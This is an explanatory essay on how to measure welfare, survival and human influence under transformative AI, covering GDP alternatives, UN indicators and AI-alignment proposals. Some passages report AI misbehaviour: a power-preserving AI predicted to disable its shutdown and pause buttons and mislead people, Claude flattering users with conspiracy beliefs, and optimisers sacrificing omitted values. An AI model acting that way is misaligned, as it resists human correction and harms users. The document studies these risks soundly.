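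A bigger problem for judging transformative AI is that each person imagines giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A translator might demand $500 to give it up because rivals who kept it would take all the work, even if translators as a group were better off before AI existed. Dependence causes a similar error. A user who can no longer cope without an AI companion would demand a lot of money to give it up, and the method would count all of it as a benefit. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that they leave out addiction and the loss of expertise.

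### Income by household

Some measures keep the usual definition of income and change only how statisticians report it. Distributional national accounts, for example, divide an official income total among households. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis does this for personal income, and BEA (2026) also calculates separate inflation rates for households at different income levels, because rich and poor households buy different things. If AI made legal and financial advice nearly free while rents kept rising, a single inflation rate would overstate how much poor households had gained.

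The agency can then plot a growth incidence curve, which shows how fast real income grew for each tenth of households, from poorest to richest. A flat line means everyone's income grew by the same percentage. As BEA explains, an upward slope means higher-income households gained more and inequality rose. According to the think tank Equitable Growth (2026), real income grew 2.1 percent overall in 2025 but only 1.5 percent for the poorest fifth of households.

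Median income is simpler and easier to forecast. In the earlier example of 80 workers and 20 owners, mean income rises by 27 percent and median income falls by 20 percent. The economists' forecasts for 2050 show a smaller gap. With rapid AI progress, GDP is about 25 percent higher than in their main forecast, but the median household's income is only 7 percent higher.

The median doesn't reflect how people far from the middle are doing. It wouldn't change if the poorest third of households lost all their income. Distributional accounts don't have this problem, but their results depend on the method. Center for Jobs' *How Different Studies Measure Income Inequality in the US* (2026) cites an influential 2003 study by Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, which found that the top tenth received 91 percent of income growth between 1979 and 2002. Researchers who objected to the study's method developed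 other measures and got different results.

AI could make the choice of method matter even more. Personal income excludes the profits that companies keep and any rise in the value of their shares. If AI companies reinvest nearly everything they earn, their owners could become far richer, which would show up in wealth statistics but hardly change the official income distribution.

### Life satisfaction

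In surveys of life satisfaction, people weigh up their own lives, so economists don't have to put a dollar value on friendship. The surveys can therefore pick up effects that nobody thought to list in advance. If AI left people richer but bored or humiliated, their answers might show it long before anyone agreed on how to measure those feelings.

Survey averages are hard to interpret when changes are large. Even a doubling of income goes with a difference of only about half a point, so a very different society can have much the same average, and a reader might easily dismiss the small fall that economists forecast under rapid AI progress. Surveys could also hide gradual losses if people adjust their expectations, since someone who grows up with no influence over the government may not miss having it.

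AI could also influence survey answers directly. People who spend hours a day with a flattering chatbot may rate their lives highly, and it would be hard to tell whether their lives had improved or only their ratings had. Asking about specific feelings helps a little. Some surveys measure how many people felt lonely for much of the previous day, but an AI companion that isolates its users might also stop them from feeling lonely.

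### What people are able to do

The economist Amartya Sen objects to judging lives by either income or satisfaction. In his capability approach, he judges them by what people are really able to do and be, such as staying healthy, taking part in politics or appearing in public without shame. In his standard example, a person who fasts may eat as little as a person who starves, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

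The same distinction applies to AI. One patient may consult an AI doctor because it is better, and another because no human doctors are left. Their health and spending might be identical, but the second patient has lost an option. On this view, losing the ability to run your own life makes you worse off even if you are comfortable and content.

It is hard to turn this into a number, since surveys mostly record what people do, not what they could have done. Sen also never fixed a list of capabilities and preferred to leave that to public debate. The best-known attempt is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN has published since 1990. It converts health, education and income to scales from 0 to 1 and combines them as

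HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Health is measured by life expectancy, on a scale from 20 to 85 years. Education covers the schooling that adults have had and that children can expect. Income per person is measured on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $75,000.

The HDI counts any income above $75,000 as $75,000. The United States is already close to that limit, so if AI made Americans ten times as rich, the extra income would barely change their score. The cap suits an index designed to compare poor and middle-income countries, but it means the HDI would show the difference between a modest AI boom and an explosive one only through longer lives and more schooling. Although the index is based on the idea of freedom, it doesn't measure political freedom or personal choice.

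### Dashboards

In 2009, a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended that governments shift their attention from production to people's well-being, and that they judge sustainability separately. The aspects of well-being it listed included health, education, social connections, insecurity, and political voice. It favoured a dashboard of separate indicators over a single number, which it compared to a car dial that added the speed to the remaining fuel and so would be no use to the driver.

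The latest and most official dashboard is in the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026). UN member states had asked for a limited set of indicators to use alongside GDP, and Stiglitz was also a member of this group. It proposes 31, nearly half of them from the UN's existing development goals:

| Part of the dashboard | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
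| Current well-being | 14 | Disposable income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 percent, poverty, women's pay compared with men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Produced capital, trust in other people, environmental assets |

The group illustrates the need for this with healthy life expectancy in Northern America, which stalled in the early 2010s and began to fall even before Covid, while GDP per person kept growing. The group also expects that AI could bring much faster productivity growth, mass unemployment and new weapons, possibly all at once, and calls it "myopic" to judge the technology by its contribution to GDP alone.

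Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics, according to the United Nations (2026), and talks that resumed in November are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution. The main dispute is over headline numbers. Some governments want none, some want a few, and others want a single index.

### One index or many indicators

Suppose AI raises disposable income by 30 percent and life expectancy by two years over a decade, while loneliness doubles and the richest 1 percent come to own half of all wealth. A dashboard would show all four changes but not whether the country is better off overall. Supporters and opponents of AI could both quote it accurately by choosing the figures that favor their side.

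An index gives an answer, but someone has to decide how much each part counts, and that decision can be hard to spot. The HDI gives equal weight to health, education and income. In a country where people live to 78, its formula treats an increase in income from $37,500 to $75,000 as equivalent to about seven extra years of life, while doubling income again adds nothing to the score. In Jones and Klenow's formula, doubling an average American's consumption is worth about 11 extra years, and the next doubling is worth the same, or slightly less as lives become more valuable. A country that grew rich on AI but lost some years of life could rise on one index and fall on the other.

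The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP describes several ways to set weights. Researchers can derive them from statistical patterns, but these don't show what people ought to care about. Expert panels and public consultations make the value judgments explicit, though the results depend on who takes part and how the organizers word the questions. Researchers can also infer people's priorities from their choices, or from how strongly health or income predicts life satisfaction. Jones and Klenow take this last approach of inferring priorities, deriving the value of life from the extra pay people demand for dangerous work. They quote the economist Martin Ravallion, who criticizes the HDI and similar measures as "mashup indices" with arbitrary weights.

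Preference-based weights are easier to defend, but they are estimated from choices people make in today's world. For example, researchers can study dangerous jobs to estimate how much extra pay workers want for a slightly higher risk of death. The same method can't be used to estimate how much people would pay to keep elections meaningful, because nobody has ever had to make that purchase.

The UN group considered two headline numbers. One would adjust household income per person according to how a country's inequality compares with a fixed reference level. The other would also reduce the figure when health, the environment or some other condition fell short of a benchmark. The group couldn't agree on either, partly because researchers have estimated suitable weights for health but not yet for many of the other conditions.

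Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed reactions to the report and found the experts divided in the same way. Some think only another single number can compete with GDP, while others think reducing well-being to one number defeats the purpose. For a decision about AI, it makes sense to use a dashboard to see what would change, and then state the weights behind any overall verdict so that others can try their own.

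### What GDP still does well

GDP has advantages that none of these alternatives can match. Most large economies publish it every quarter, using shared international rules, and most people know roughly what it means. Several of the UN group's indicators currently appear two to four years late. If AI pushed growth to 15 percent a year, output would be 32 to 75 percent higher by the time those indicators appeared.

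GDP is also fairly hard to manipulate. Statisticians assemble it from company accounts, tax records and trade figures, which should be consistent with one another, so a government that wants to inflate it has to falsify many records. A government could inflate the results of a satisfaction survey much more easily, by changing the wording. Higher output has paid for schools, hospitals and clean water, which is a large part of why broader measures of welfare rank countries much as GDP does.

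That ranking is the best argument for using GDP as a shortcut, since a 35 percent error might hardly matter if AI multiplied output by fifty. But the correlation of 0.98 is so high mainly because incomes in the sample differ by a factor of more than 64. It shows that GDP can be used to distinguish Malawi from France, and is much weaker evidence that GDP can be used to judge whether one future for the same country is better than another.

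People also consume most of the output in every country in the sample, from 66 percent in China to 92 percent in Malawi, which might not be true in an automated economy. In the hypothetical country where AI quadruples GDP and households consume 15 percent of it, consumption falls. None of the 13 countries has a consumption share close to that, so the correlation across them can't show how well GDP would track welfare there.

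### Unequal gains, extinction and lost influence

Suppose a government had adopted one of these measures before transformative AI arrived. The measures differ a lot in whether they would have revealed that most people were missing out on the gains, that there was a chance of extinction, or that people were losing influence:

| Measure | Unequal gains | A chance of extinction | Loss of influence |
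|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | No | No | No |
| Jones and Klenow's welfare measure | Yes | No | No |
| GDP-B | Only with results for each group | No | No |
| Distributional accounts | Yes | No | No |
| Median income | Partly | No | No |
| Life satisfaction | Partly | Only if people worry about it | Only if people notice and mind |
| Human Development Index | No | No | No |
| Capability approach | Yes | Possibly | Yes, but without standard data |
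| UN dashboard | Yes | No | Barely |

Welfare measures leave out extinction risk because they are calculated from data on past years. A society that took a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and survived would report the same income, life expectancy and inequality as one that took no risk. Any warning of that risk has to come from a forecast.

Per-person measures can fail even after a disaster. In an early version of their paper on population, Adhami, Bils and colleagues point out that killing a fifth of a country's people would be a tragedy even if everyone else consumed as much as before, though consumption per person wouldn't change. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, correct this by counting people as well as what each of them consumes:

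welfare growth = v(c) × population growth + growth in consumption per person

The weight *v*(*c*) is the value-of-life ratio from Jones's work on extinction, and the paper puts it at about 5 for the United States. At that value, losing a fifth of the population is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by more than 60 percent. The correction also makes a big difference in ordinary times. From 1960 to 2019, welfare grew by an average of 6.2 percent a year across 101 countries, while consumption per person grew by 2.1 percent. Not everyone accepts that having more people in itself makes a country better off, and the paper doesn't argue that they should. The measure also covers only one year at a time, so a danger that hasn't yet killed anyone doesn't affect it.

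Jones and Klenow's formula could include extinction risk if someone supplied an estimate. A 10 percent chance of immediate extinction lowers life expectancy by a tenth, which under the formula would be equivalent to losing more than a third of Americans' consumption. But the hard part is estimating the probability of extinction, and the formula doesn't provide a way to do that.

Loss of influence, by contrast, is missing because most of these measures were never meant to cover it, although researchers could measure some of it now. Oman's fall in child deaths under autocratic rule raised its HDI score just as much as the same fall would have if the country had held free elections.

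The Stiglitz commission included political voice, but the UN dashboard has no indicator of whether people can vote a government out or change what it does. Its closest indicators are satisfaction with public services and confidence in the civil service. This may be partly because some of those consulted warned the group behind the dashboard against politically sensitive indicators. If AI made government offices faster and more polite, both measures could improve while citizens lost their power over the people, or the systems, in charge.

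## Choosing measures of survival, human influence and flourishing

The official welfare measures leave out the chance of extinction and barely cover people's influence over their governments. AI alignment researchers, and philosophers and economists who share their concerns, have proposed ways to fill these gaps. Some proposals are forecasts, and others are indicators that people with the right data can track now. The rest are philosophical standards that define a good outcome but give no practical way to measure it.

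### Surviving and flourishing

The simplest forecast to put beside a growth figure is the probability that humanity survives. It covers the largest possible loss, but it treats every future in which people survive as equally good. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, therefore splits the value of the future into two factors:

value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century that would make the future almost worthless, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. F is how good the future would be on average if no such catastrophe happened, as a percentage of the best future people could realistically achieve.

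Suppose S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The future is then worth 8 percent of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Raising F to 100 percent would bring it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Even raising F to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing the risk.

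In general, perfecting survival gains F × (1 − S), while perfecting the quality of the future gains S × (1 − F). The second is larger whenever S is greater than F:

| Chance of survival (S) | Quality if people survive (F) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best feasible future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
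| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 50% | 90% | 45 points | 5 points | 0.1 |

The first three rows use MacAskill's numbers. The last row represents the view of someone who thinks catastrophe is quite likely but almost any future without one would be wonderful.

S is a forecast, but F also depends on a philosophical standard. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of what the person making the estimate thinks could happen. Two people who expect the same future can disagree about F if one of them thinks a much better one is possible. A world that seems marvellous by today's standards might still have an F of 1 percent.

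Jones's formula for utility gives the opposite result. With γ = 2, average Americans already have six sevenths of the maximum utility, so F would be about 86 percent even if people got no richer. If the chance of survival were 80 percent, improving it would then matter more than improving F. MacAskill's F is much lower partly because it covers things the formula ignores, such as how people use resources beyond Earth and how they treat AI systems that might deserve rights.

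The chance of survival and F may also be linked. MacAskill describes a world that is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. On average, the chance of survival is still 80 percent and F is still 10 percent. But a world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably badly run, so preventing the catastrophe saves a future with an average F of only 1.9 percent. Similarly, if reckless competition makes growth faster and institutions worse, a high growth forecast is a reason to expect a lower F.

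The arithmetic alone doesn't show what people should work on, because improving F may be much harder than improving S. MacAskill considers this the biggest weakness in the argument. For example, one company can fund research on AI safety, but good rules for space or for the rights of AI systems may need international agreement.

Nobody knows what the best future looks like, so MacAskill suggests aiming for "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future. It would have very little existential risk, keep many possible futures open and make major decisions thoughtfully. People can check whether they still have the power to choose a different course, even though they can't measure F today.

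### Tracking how much institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues' account of why institutions need people suggests indicators that governments could track now, such as households' share of total spending, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and how often officials overrule the AI systems that advise them.

National accounts and tax records already cover spending and wages. A fall in consumer spending from about 70 percent of US GDP to 50 percent during a boom would be a warning sign, though not proof, since people might own the new investments and be saving by choice.

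Data on how often officials overrule AI is harder to interpret. An official who never disagrees with an AI adviser may have an excellent adviser, or may have stopped checking its advice. A government could also require a human signature on every decision, which would make people look more involved without giving them more control. Having an office work without AI for a week would better test whether its staff could take over again.

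### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to define human power precisely enough for an AI system to pursue it. They measure a person's power by how many different goals the person could achieve, whatever the person actually wants. For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability *C* that the person would achieve it if they tried. With their preferred settings, the person's power in bits is

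power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Someone who can choose among eight goals and be sure of achieving the chosen one scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses can lead to four outcomes, each with probability one half once its toss is chosen, and scores log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

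The formula also accounts for human error, so adding options can reduce power. In a simple model, a person who picks the right one of two options 88 percent of the time, and makes more mistakes as the list gets longer, has the most power with about six options. With 20 options, that person has hardly more power than with two.

Heitzig and Potham combine the power of different people by converting each person's power *I* into a penalty of 2^(−I) and adding the penalties. The penalty is 1 for someone with no choice, one half for someone with a single choice between two options, and close to zero for someone with very many options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives this kind of penalty from axioms and converts the total back into bits by taking −log₂.

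Suppose AI-driven growth increases an owner's reliable options from 8 to 64 and cuts a worker's from 8 to 2:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's power | 3 bits | 6 bits |
| Worker's power | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Average power | 3 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Total penalty | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Combined power, −log₂(penalty) | 2 bits | 0.96 bits |

Average power rises, just as average income might, but combined power falls by half. If the worker then lost their last choice between two options, no gain to the owner could make up for that loss.

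That protection holds only against gains to one other person. Suppose three people have one either-or choice each. If one of them loses it and the other two each end up with more than four options, the total penalty falls and the change scores as an improvement. The 2026 paper includes a parameter ξ that makes the penalty 2^(−ξI). A higher ξ strengthens the protection, so whoever sets it decides how many people's gains can justify taking away someone's last choice. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to a million others takes a ξ of about 20.

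Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in a tiny simulated world, where a locked door separated a simulated person from the place they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know where that place was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Their analysis also predicts less welcome behaviour. An AI that tried to increase human power would often disable a button that could destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if someone pressed the button. If it considered itself helpful enough, it might disable its pause button too. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour when false beliefs would help them cooperate.

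Heitzig and Potham accept that their formula almost certainly misses some aspects of power, so they have the AI favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. For now, the formula is a philosophical standard expressed partly in mathematics. Nobody can list every goal that people in a country might have and estimate their chances of achieving each one, and Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation to later work.

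### How AI assistants treat their users

It is easier to measure how an AI assistant behaves. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested whether assistants support people's ability to shape their own future. They had an AI model write 3,000 messages from imaginary users, 500 for each of six behaviours. Another model graded the replies of 25 assistants, the newest of which was GPT-5:

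| What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Respect the user's values, even unusual ones | 42.1% |
| Correct false information in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Leave important life decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Help students think instead of giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Decline to become, say, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

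Newer models sometimes scored worse. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent on declining such relationships, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent.

The grading depends on contested judgments. In some tests, a user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, and the assistant loses points for steering the user towards a choice that pays better, which some people would consider good advice. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to rate 900 of the replies. The raters disagreed so much that the AI grader came closer to their average than individual raters typically did.

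*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is an Anthropic-led study of 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe.

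In one severe pattern, users asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages and instructions on when to send them, then kept returning for the next message. In another, Claude enthusiastically agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm appeared in roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5 percent of those about health, and under 1 percent of those about software.

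Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018 percent, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

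In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this was because Claude changed, its users changed, or different people were leaving ratings.

Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to conversations in general. They approved much less often when they had come to regret an action, but not when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. A company that trains AI on such ratings could therefore reward disempowering behaviour. In a test with 360 artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did little to encourage or discourage such behaviour.

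This study is the most useful of the indicators for tracking how AI affects individuals, because it covers real behaviour and Anthropic could repeat it every month. But it depends on Anthropic sharing the results, and the company's own models do the rating. Those ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which on a four-level scale would still allow many moderate cases to be rated severe.

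The study also covers people's control over their own lives, but would miss most losses of political or economic influence. Everybody in a country could have healthy conversations with Claude while their votes stopped mattering. Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two kinds of loss might be connected. People who work with AI may outcompete people who don't, and if AI shifts its users' work away from their values, more and more of the economy and culture will move in that direction.

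### A standard for flourishing

Some benchmarks score AI models on how well their answers support human flourishing. They can help identify bad advice, but they are weak evidence of how people's lives are going, because even excellent advice about saving for retirement doesn't help someone with no income.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes a standard for the whole economy that defines value as a contribution to the lasting ability of people and communities to flourish, within social and environmental limits and with attention to who benefits. Prices, profits and GDP remain useful as partial signals.

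Under this definition, AI gets credit only for improvements that wouldn't have happened without it. If life expectancy would have risen by two years anyway, those two years don't count. Ruan also doubts that satisfying people's preferences is enough when AI can change what they want. People need to be able to refuse, leave and change their minds.

The largest difference from ordinary welfare indices is that gains elsewhere can't make up for some losses. Suppose a project adds 10 points to a town's income score and takes 5 points off its health score. An index with equal weights would count that as an improvement, but Ruan would not if the project pushed health below an agreed minimum.

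Minimums like this would stop extra consumption from hiding severe harm, but they will rarely affect a decision if they are very low. High minimums may rule out every option, including leaving things as they are, since many people already live in poverty or poor health. Ruan hasn't yet proposed specific levels, and the theory has no equations.

Ruan's dimensions of flourishing are physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Many people would object to a government that tried to improve their spiritual lives. Ruan responds that the people affected should help choose the dimensions, weights and minimums, and be able to challenge the results. This is a reasonable approach if they still have enough influence for their objections to matter.

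### What happens when a measure becomes a target

A measure that works well for observation can fail once people or AI systems try to maximize it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Growiec and Prettner apply this to GDP per person and reported life satisfaction, which they consider imperfect proxies for human flourishing. An AI that pursued either one might increase it in ways that make people's lives worse.

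In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI whose goal counts only some of the things people care about. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, getting more of one thing means having less of another. The paper proves that if the AI keeps optimizing until it settles on a final state, everything people care about that is missing from its goal ends up at its minimum. If any of those things were above its minimum, the AI could still take resources from it to improve its score.

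Their example is a system that recommends online content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention and space, the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. Suppose the system counts only revenue and engagement, and that nothing can fall below zero. One possible path is:

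| | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Community | System's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system's score and the true value rise together, so anyone checking the results would conclude that the target works. The true value then falls below where it started, while the score keeps rising. Similarly, a long period in which GDP and welfare rose together doesn't guarantee that pursuing more GDP will always raise welfare.

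The minimum might be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when true value is certain to end up below any given level. First, for every level of true value, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one of the omitted things must be able to fall far enough.

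These results assume that the AI optimizes relentlessly, that nobody changes its goal, and that everything people value uses up resources. These conditions haven't usually held when governments pursued GDP. Governments have had other aims and voters to answer to, and spending on schools and hospitals has often raised output. After full automation, that spending would no longer raise output, so GDP could become a much more dangerous target than it has been.

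Other measures can also make bad targets. A government that maximized the chance of survival might keep everyone under constant surveillance. A company that wanted better life satisfaction scores could make its chatbot more flattering, and one that wanted fewer signs of regret could train the chatbot to talk users out of their regret. Developers could raise their scores on an agency benchmark by making assistants ask needless questions. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use their benchmark's scores as targets.

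Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. An AI could hold everything outside its goal constant, but somebody would need to know what "everything" includes. Alternatively, people could keep revising the goal to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the AI doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can respond, or stop them from changing its goal.

Fast growth makes the second remedy harder to use. With growth of 30 percent a year, the economy might double before the slower indicators on the UN dashboard showed that a target had gone wrong. For the same reason, human influence needs more protection than most other items on a list of indicators. It lets people correct mistakes in the other measures, and a society that loses it may be stuck with the last target it chose.

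### Comparing the proposals

The proposals differ in whether they could give a warning in time, how easily someone could manipulate them, and whose values they reflect:

| Proposal | Type | Could it warn people in time? | Resistance to gaming | Who sets the values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of survival | Forecast | Yes, though nobody can check it in time | Weak, since people can quote whichever expert suits them | Nearly everyone wants to survive |
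| Quality of the future (F) | Philosophical standard and forecast | Only as a rough estimate | Weak | Whoever makes the estimate |
| Institutions' need for people | Indicator | Probably, if they track it early | Fair for tax and spending data, weak for human sign-offs | People who want to keep their influence |
| Formal measure of power | Philosophical standard | Not yet | Mostly untested | Whoever lists the goals and sets ξ |
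| Agency benchmark | Indicator | Yes, before a model's release | Weak, since developers can train for it | The researchers who write the grading rules |
| Ratings of real conversations | Indicator | Yes, for harm to individual users | Fair if outsiders can check the data | Users in principle, the rating model in practice |
| Ruan's flourishing value | Philosophical standard | Not yet | Unknown | The people affected, if they get a say |

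None of these measures does well on all three tests, so no single one should replace GDP. Tax and spending data and conversation ratings are the most practical to track now, ideally with independent evaluators checking them. These indicators could look fine until the day of a catastrophe, so a survival forecast has to accompany them. The philosophical standards are most useful for noticing what the indicators leave out.

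### Questions to ask beside a growth forecast

Anyone who cites a growth forecast as a reason to build advanced AI should also be able to answer these questions:

1. How likely is a catastrophe if AI becomes as capable as the forecast assumes, and who made that estimate?
2. If people survive, how far would their future fall short of what they could have had?
3. How much of the government's revenue and the economy's essential work would still come from people?
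4. Who would have fewer real choices than today, and would anyone be left with none?
5. If a company or an AI system cared only about the number in the forecast, what would it sacrifice to raise it?
6. How long would people need to notice a mistake and change course, and how much would the economy grow in that time?
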